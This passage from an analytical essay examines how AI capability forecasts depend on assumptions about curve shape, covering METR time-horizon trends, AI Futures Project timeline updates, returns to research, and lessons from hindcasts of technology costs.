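Moss notes that these intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human completion times as known. A METR researcher commented that the fit left out data going back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the scores differed by only about 3 points, but the trend had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

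A short calculation shows why curves that differ so much later can look alike now. Suppose the growth rate rises by c doublings per year each year, and the forecaster fits a straight line to T years of evenly spread data. The true curve is furthest from the line at the two ends, by

c × T² / 12

doublings. With c = 0.5 and three years of data, that is 0.375 doublings, or a factor of 1.3. Four years after the data end, the gap is 7.4 doublings, or a factor of about 170. By comparison, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

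Errors in the level of the horizon matter much less than errors in its growth rate. Moss calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21.1 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, because a few very hard tasks lower the success rate. The gap is 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, using the lower figure delays any forecast date by 20 months, however distant the target. The size of the gap is disputed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's, while Moss's figures for random tasks are far below METR's.

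### The acceleration parameter

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One input, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how the increase in effective compute needed for each doubling of the time horizon compares with that needed for the previous one. At 1, every doubling takes the same increase, and below 1, each takes less than the last.

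If effective compute grows steadily, the same factor applies to time. Let the next doubling take D months and each later one d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

months. When d is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only D / (1 − d) months, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The table gives the wait in months when D is 4.

| Factor d | 10 doublings | 15 doublings | 20 doublings |
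|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 50 | 86 | 132 |
| 1.00 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 43 | 51 |
| 0.90 | 26 | 32 | 35 |

The shape matters more the further away the target is. Changing d from 1.00 to 0.90 moves the forecast date 14 months earlier for a target 10 doublings away and 45 months earlier for one 20 doublings away.

In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR reported that this factor alone can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on it. The note also gives an argument for eventual acceleration. An AI that could do everything a human can would have an infinite time horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity.

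METR researcher Thomas Kwa dropped time horizons from his simpler model partly for this reason. The model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and gives a median date of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development. In it, the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve in effective compute, and a parameter v sets how steep the curve is. Going from half of the tasks to 99% requires the natural log of effective compute to rise by 4.6/v. If software grows 5-fold and compute 2.6-fold a year, that takes 2.7 years at the fast end of Kwa's range for v and 7.5 years at the slow end, before counting any speed-up from automation.

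Kwa varied the parameters one at a time. The steepness of the S-curve and the rate at which software gets harder to improve delayed the date most, and the others had modest effects. He calls his parameter ranges "basically educated guesses". So a model without time horizons still depends mostly on assumptions about shape, although its dates vary less.

Earlier forecasts show a similar effect. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. Davidson's later model used the same method to estimate its compute requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. With Davidson's own settings, it gave 2040. Some of the ten-year difference may come from other inputs.

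### What moved the AI Futures dates

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both moved their Automated Coder medians earlier.

| Forecaster | Current doubling time (months) | 80% horizon required | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 5.5 to 4 | 3 years to 1 year | late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| Lifland | 5.5 to 4.5 | no change listed | early 2032 to mid-2030 |

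The forecasters also switched to METR's new task set and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because they made these changes at the same time as they shortened the doubling time, the shift in forecast dates can't be attributed to the shorter doubling time alone.

Even in the simplest model, how much of a forecast's shift is due to each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. With exponential growth, cutting the requirement from 3 years to 1 removes 1.6 doublings. That moves the forecast 8.7 months earlier if the forecaster changes the requirement first, while each doubling still takes 5.5 months, but 6.3 months earlier if the doubling time changes first. Lifland's median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's without a listed change in the requirement, which suggests that the requirement was not decisive.

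The small difference between their doubling times comes from their priors. Lifland's sense is that Kokotajlo gives a little less weight to a return to the older, slower trend. Kokotajlo estimates 3.0 doublings per year and Lifland 2.67, compared with METR's 1.86 for the whole period and 4.12 since 2024. Each estimate equals a weighted average of METR's two rates, with 50% of the weight on the recent rate for Kokotajlo and 36% for Lifland. The old estimate of 5.5 months corresponds to a weight of 14%.

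In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead added two ways to set the date that depend less on the shape of the horizon curve. They did so because people disagree strongly about how fast the horizon trend will accelerate, and because it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). One method uses company revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

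The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. Setting the factor d to 0.9 instead of 1 would move the date only about 3 months earlier, because the target is only a few doublings away.

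However, this method is more sensitive to the starting point. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and starting there would add 4.6 doublings, or 23 months. Coding uplift is also hard to measure. His estimate draws on an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4, an external estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, a range METR considered biased downwards.

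The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. In the update, the forecasters concede that they may have subconsciously picked parameters that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. The AI Futures Project published another update in November 2026, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

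### Returns to research

Acceleration would come mainly from AI doing AI research, so a shape prior can use evidence on how research effort turns into progress. Erdil and colleagues worked with a standard equation from growth economics, in which A is the efficiency of a technology and I is the research effort:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The exponent β sets how much harder progress gets as the technology improves, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

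Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. Replacing I with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and efficiency goes to infinity in finite time. If r is below 1, growth slows, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, a factor of the same kind as d.

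For each of four areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the total efficiency gain, too little to estimate four parameters without a prior. They gave λ and β independent half-Cauchy priors with a scale of 1, so each had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.08 to 12.7. They measured effort by counting the people who had published on each subject. The next table compares the resulting prior on r with the posteriors. The last column gives the range implied by the published percentiles.

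| Area | 5th percentile of r | Median | 95th percentile | Probability that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.03 | 1.0 | 37.5 | 50% |
| Computer vision | 0.82 | 1.44 | 2.42 | 75% to 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 1.58 | 3.67 | 75% to 95% |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 1.28 | 3.54 | 6.90 | over 95% |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | 0.25 | 1.08 | 3.10 | 50% to 75% |

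The prior's upper bound for r is 1,400 times its lower bound. A single observation cut that factor to between 3 and 13. It narrowed the intervals for the separate exponents much less, and for computer vision the interval for β still runs from 0.22 to 4.05. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the data determine only r, the ratio of their growth rates.

Some of the narrowing comes from the setup. To keep the prior reasonable, the researchers chose a time scale that makes steady exponential growth in both effort and efficiency the typical outcome. They found this choice matters a lot, because the update tends to attribute slower progress partly to low returns. The results also depend on measuring effort by the number of authors, an assumption the data were too sparse to test.

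Their best data, 255 measurements of the chess program Stockfish, give a lower estimate of r. A maximum likelihood fit without a prior produced r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is not significantly below 1. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort would have given 2.4. The posterior medians for the four areas with one observation each are fairly close to the ratios calculated this way, so they may also be too high.

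Kwa's ranges for labour, compute and software difficulty imply total returns between 0.8 and 3.3, similar to the interval for computer vision. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adjusts the evidence on returns for compute bottlenecks and for AI that gets smarter, and estimates a chance of about 60% that software progress keeps accelerating after an initial speed-up. That is close to even odds, so for now it supports giving substantial weight to both accelerating and non-accelerating curves.

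### Do shape priors only restate opinion?

A prior on a curve's shape can simply turn the forecaster's opinion into a date. This happened in one of Moss's fits, which used a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from its prior, so presenting it as a finding from METR's data would mislead readers.

Extending a straight line is a shape prior too. It gives the exponential all of the probability, which is a stronger claim than most forecasters would defend. As with the parts of a mixture prior, curves that predict the data about equally well keep the weights the forecaster gave them, but the forecaster can at least show how those weights affect the date. With equal weights on Moss's straight line and quadratic, the mean date for a 125-year horizon is about March 2031. Moving ten percentage points of weight from one curve to the other shifts that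 date by three months.

The weights can also rest on evidence from outside the series, such as the returns to research in other kinds of software, or the limits on how long reinforcement-learning budgets can keep multiplying. Unlike the singularity date, r moved a long way from its prior in three of the four areas once the data were included. Comparing the prior with the posterior is a simple test of how much of a forecast is opinion, and it takes one extra line in a table.

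The evidence has to be independent of the prior, though. Erdil and colleagues warn against a "double update", in which a forecaster builds data into the prior and then updates on the same data. Someone who favours an accelerating curve because METR's chart bends upwards, and then fits that curve to the same chart, counts the bend twice. Erdil and colleagues recommend starting with a vague prior and adding any other reasons as explicit evidence.

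More data should eventually show which curve fits better. In the example with c = 0.5, the ends of the curve would be a full doubling above the best straight line once the record was 4.9 years long, about two years from now. Moss's straight line and quadratic also give dates ten months apart for when the horizon reaches one month. METR's current tasks can't show which date is right, because one month is far beyond their 16-hour limit.

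## Which approach has forecast better

In hindcasts of technology costs, forecasts fitted to long data records have done better than those fitted to short ones. Forecasts fitted to past costs have also beaten expert judgement. There is much less evidence on AI forecasts, some of which have been far too high and others far too low.

### Longer records gave smaller errors

Farmer and Lafond based each of their 6,391 hindcasts on only five yearly changes in cost. They chose this short window to get as many test forecasts as possible from short series, not because they thought it forecast best. When they tried longer windows, the errors fell steadily as the window grew to 16 changes, roughly as they should if each technology's growth rate is constant. They got similar results up to 35 changes, although only five series were long enough for that.

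Comparing long and short windows tests a prior. Suppose a forecaster has five recent yearly changes and uses the average of the eleven before them as the prior. Under a random walk with a constant growth rate, the posterior mean is the plain average of all sixteen. The long window therefore gives the long-run rate and the short window gives the recent trend, and the long-run rate forecast better. If growth rates had often changed permanently, the older years would have misled the forecaster and the short windows should have done better.

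The published errors exaggerate the advantage of a longer window, because Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the noise estimated from the same window, and a short window gives a poor estimate. The error formula given earlier, without carry-over between years, gives an expected square of this scaled error ten years ahead of 105 with four changes and 19 with sixteen, a 5.6-fold drop. The better noise estimate accounts for a factor of 2.6 and the better growth-rate estimate for only 2.2. The longer window reduces the typical error of the forecast itself by 8% one year ahead, 24% at five years, 32% at ten and 39% at twenty.

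At long horizons, costs also fell slightly more slowly than the hindcasts predicted. Up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish this bias from chance. Beyond that, they found some evidence that the bias was real, though from fewer series. A prior that pulled unusually fast five-year trends towards a slower average might have removed part of the bias, but they did not test one.

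### How far to trust the pooled errors

The total of 6,391 forecasts overstates the strength of the evidence, because long series produce far more forecasts than short ones. Going by the lengths of the series, the 79-year record for American milk supplies 1,270 forecasts, or 20% of the total. Six series (milk, transistors, DRAM, solar modules, magnesium and aluminium) supply 55%. Only nine series are long enough for a forecast 20 years ahead, and milk accounts for 45% of the forecasts at that horizon. Farmer and Lafond found that the main pattern held when they weighted every technology equally or dropped a random half of them.

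The forecasts also overlap, since hindcasts from 1960 and 1961 share most of their data. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated many copies of the dataset from their model and ran the same hindcasts on each to see how much the results varied by chance. When 63% of each year's shock carried over into the next year's change, the real errors fitted the predicted distribution, and 16% to 21% of the simulated datasets fitted worse, depending on how fit was measured. With 25% carry-over, only 0.1% to 1.1% fitted worse.

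That is a weaker check than it seems, because they had chosen 63% to match the size of those same errors. Lafond and colleagues had the same difficulty in their follow-up, which forecasts costs from cumulative production. Their estimates for individual technologies averaged 19%, while fitting the forecast errors suggested about 40%. The fitted value changed with the window and the horizon, which they took as a sign that the model is partly wrong. Long-range intervals are about 18% wider with 63% than with 19%. That difference is tolerable for most purposes, and the wider interval is safer to report.

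### Time trends and production trends

A growth rate can be based on cumulative production instead of time. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws for predicting cost on 62 technologies, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie between Wright's law and a constant yearly rate.

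Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 products with random-walk versions of both laws. Their production-based forecasts used actual future production, which no real forecaster would know. Even so, those forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the time trends, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two methods also tended to miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

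The similarity arises because output of most of these products grew steadily, and cumulative production grew even more smoothly, so a fixed percentage fall in price per doubling of cumulative production becomes a fixed percentage fall per year. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated that cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year in natural logarithms and that each unit of this growth lowered the logarithm of the price by 0.380. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.121 a year, the same as the trend over time.

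The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. If cumulative production of solar modules grew half as fast, Wright's law would predict that prices fall by about 6% a year, while the time trend would still predict 11%. A forecaster who expects production growth to slow could therefore centre the prior on a slower price decline, but only if production drives cost. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between the two is well established but the causal link is not.

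### Experts against fitted trends

Many priors come from expert judgement, so it matters how well experts have forecast. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. They also made forecasts with four fitted models, using only data from before each forecast date. The models extrapolated costs against either time or installed capacity, and the longest forecasts covered ten years.

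The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC, a research centre linked to the project, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

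*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident, with actual values falling outside their ranges too often. A forecaster can correct for this before using an expert's range as a prior. If an expert's 90% ranges have contained the outcome only half of the time, but are otherwise centred correctly, the prior's standard deviation should be about 2.4 times (1.645/0.674) what the range implies. This cuts the prior's precision to about a sixth, so it takes about a sixth as many years of random-walk data to outweigh it.

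Both methods underestimated progress, with median cost forecasts above the actual 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably due to structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, social and market forces. If so, a prior built from the older record would have predicted progress that was too slow, which is the opposite of the lesson from Farmer and Lafond's longer windows.

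Six technologies judged in one year can't settle which approach forecasts better. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, five or more of the six would be too high 11% of the time. The same calculation applies to the models' win over the experts. The technologies shared the same policies and markets, so their errors were probably not independent. CMCC also warns against concluding that models beat experts in general.

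### Two misses in AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40 (*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

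Her median works out to about 2.05 doublings per year from Opus 4.5's release in late November 2025. The table shows where METR's fitted rates would have led from the same starting point.

| Basis of the forecast | Doublings per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2019 | 1.86 | 21 |
| Cotra's median | 2.05 | 24 |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 2.79 | 42 |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 4.12 | 115 |

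In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra then wrote that 24 hours by December was no longer very plausible and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, close to what the trend since 2024 implies. A lognormal curve fitted to her January percentiles gives less than a 1% chance of exceeding 100 hours.

The forecast has not been scored, because 12 hours is still below 24 and METR can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Growth from February at the old rate of 1.86 doublings a year would reach 38 hours by the end of the year from a starting point of 12 hours, but only 17 from 5.3. Cotra also had other reasons to revise. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19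 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and AI agents had written a browser and a C compiler, which would take a human weeks or months.

Extrapolating OpenAI's 2018 compute trend produced an error in the other direction, overshooting GPT-3's compute by a factor of about 290 within three years. Sevilla and colleagues' refit of the data up to the end of 2017 gives 3.24 doublings per year, with a standard error of about 0.6. Using that estimate to update a prior centred on the pre-2010 rate of 0.56 doublings per year gives 1.9 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.6 and 2.9 if it is 1.5. Later fits put the actual rate near 2.0, so either prior would have improved the forecast.

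But the same prior would have failed badly in 2012, because training compute grew far faster over the next eight years than it had before 2010. Either approach can miss by a large factor, but these cases can't show which does so more often, because people mostly revisit forecasts that missed by a lot.

### How to score a prior

Farmer and Lafond gave every technology its own growth rate, so their hindcasts don't test whether pulling the rates towards a group average improves forecasts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes something close to such a test from energy research. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate a technology's design complexity and need for customisation, rather than predict its cost. They then used the ratings to assign the technology a distribution of learning rates from similar technologies. For concentrated solar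 power, onshore wind and solar modules, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. However, wide ranges are more likely to overlap with actual costs, and experts who already knew that solar modules had become cheap may have rated them accordingly.

A direct test would use existing cost records and score each prior on years it has not seen:

- Split every series at some date and estimate its growth rate and noise from the years before it.
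- Estimate the group's mean and spread from the other technologies, again using only years before the split.
- Forecast the later years once with the technology's own rate and once with the shrunken rate.
- Score both forecasts against what happened, and average the difference over all technologies.

The usual score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Let D be the actual improvement over h years, m the forecast yearly rate and s₁ its standard deviation. If shocks are permanent with standard deviation K, the forecast has variance V = hK² + h²s₁², and

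score = −½ ln(2πV) − (D − hm)² / 2V

A higher score is better. The first term penalises vague forecasts, and the second penalises forecasts that are far from the outcome.

The table gives scores for five-year forecasts of the hypothetical technology from the earlier pooling example, which had five yearly changes averaging 0.30 in natural logarithms and noise of 0.3. The last three columns show the score under three possible rates for the following five years.

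| Prior | Forecast rate | Score if the actual rate is 0.10 | Score if it is 0.30 | Score if it is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | −1.42 | −0.87 | −1.42 |
| Four hardware technologies | 0.43 | −3.05 | −1.01 | −0.74 |
| All 53 technologies | 0.21 | −0.96 | −0.89 | −2.24 |

If the recent rate continues, the three forecasts score almost the same. A prior improves the score when the growth rate moves towards the prior's centre and makes it much worse when the rate moves away, so results from one technology are weak evidence about which prior is better.

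### Few independent series, mostly successes

The number of series needed follows from the variances of the two forecasts, V₀ without the prior and V₁ with it. If the prior is exactly right, its average gain in score is ½ ln(V₀/V₁) per series, with a standard deviation of √(1 − V₁/V₀) between series. For the hardware prior at five years, V₀ is 0.90 and V₁ is 0.56, so the average gain is 0.23 and its standard deviation is 0.61. The average gain reaches two standard errors at about 27 independent series. Ten-year forecasts need about 17 series, and one-year forecasts more than 110.

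Farmer and Lafond's data include only four hardware series. The prior from all 53 technologies is wider and helps less, so detecting its benefit at five years would take about 56 series like the invented one. Splitting each series at several dates adds forecasts but little independent evidence, as the milk record shows.

Correlation between technologies reduces the evidence further. If the score differences of n series have an average correlation of c, they carry as much information as

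n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent series. With c = 0.1, 53 series are worth about 8.5. Most of Farmer and Lafond's are chemicals from the same decades, which probably faced the same swings in demand and raw material prices.

Selection also biases the comparison, because Farmer and Lafond had already dropped the 13 technologies that did not clearly improve over their whole records. A hindcast from the early years of a surviving series therefore benefits from information that no forecaster had at the time, namely that the technology would go on to improve. Methods that extrapolate early improvement look better than they should, because a series that improved and then reversed was more likely to be dropped. A prior that allows for failure looks too pessimistic, because no failures are left to score. Testing all 66 technologies would remove this bias, but not the bias in which technologies have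 data in the first place. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias in their own dataset, which consists of examples from published studies of falling costs.

AI forecasts probably have a similar bias. Forecasters focus on training compute and time horizons because these have grown fast. Once a measure stalls, people tend to stop discussing it before anyone scores a forecast of it.
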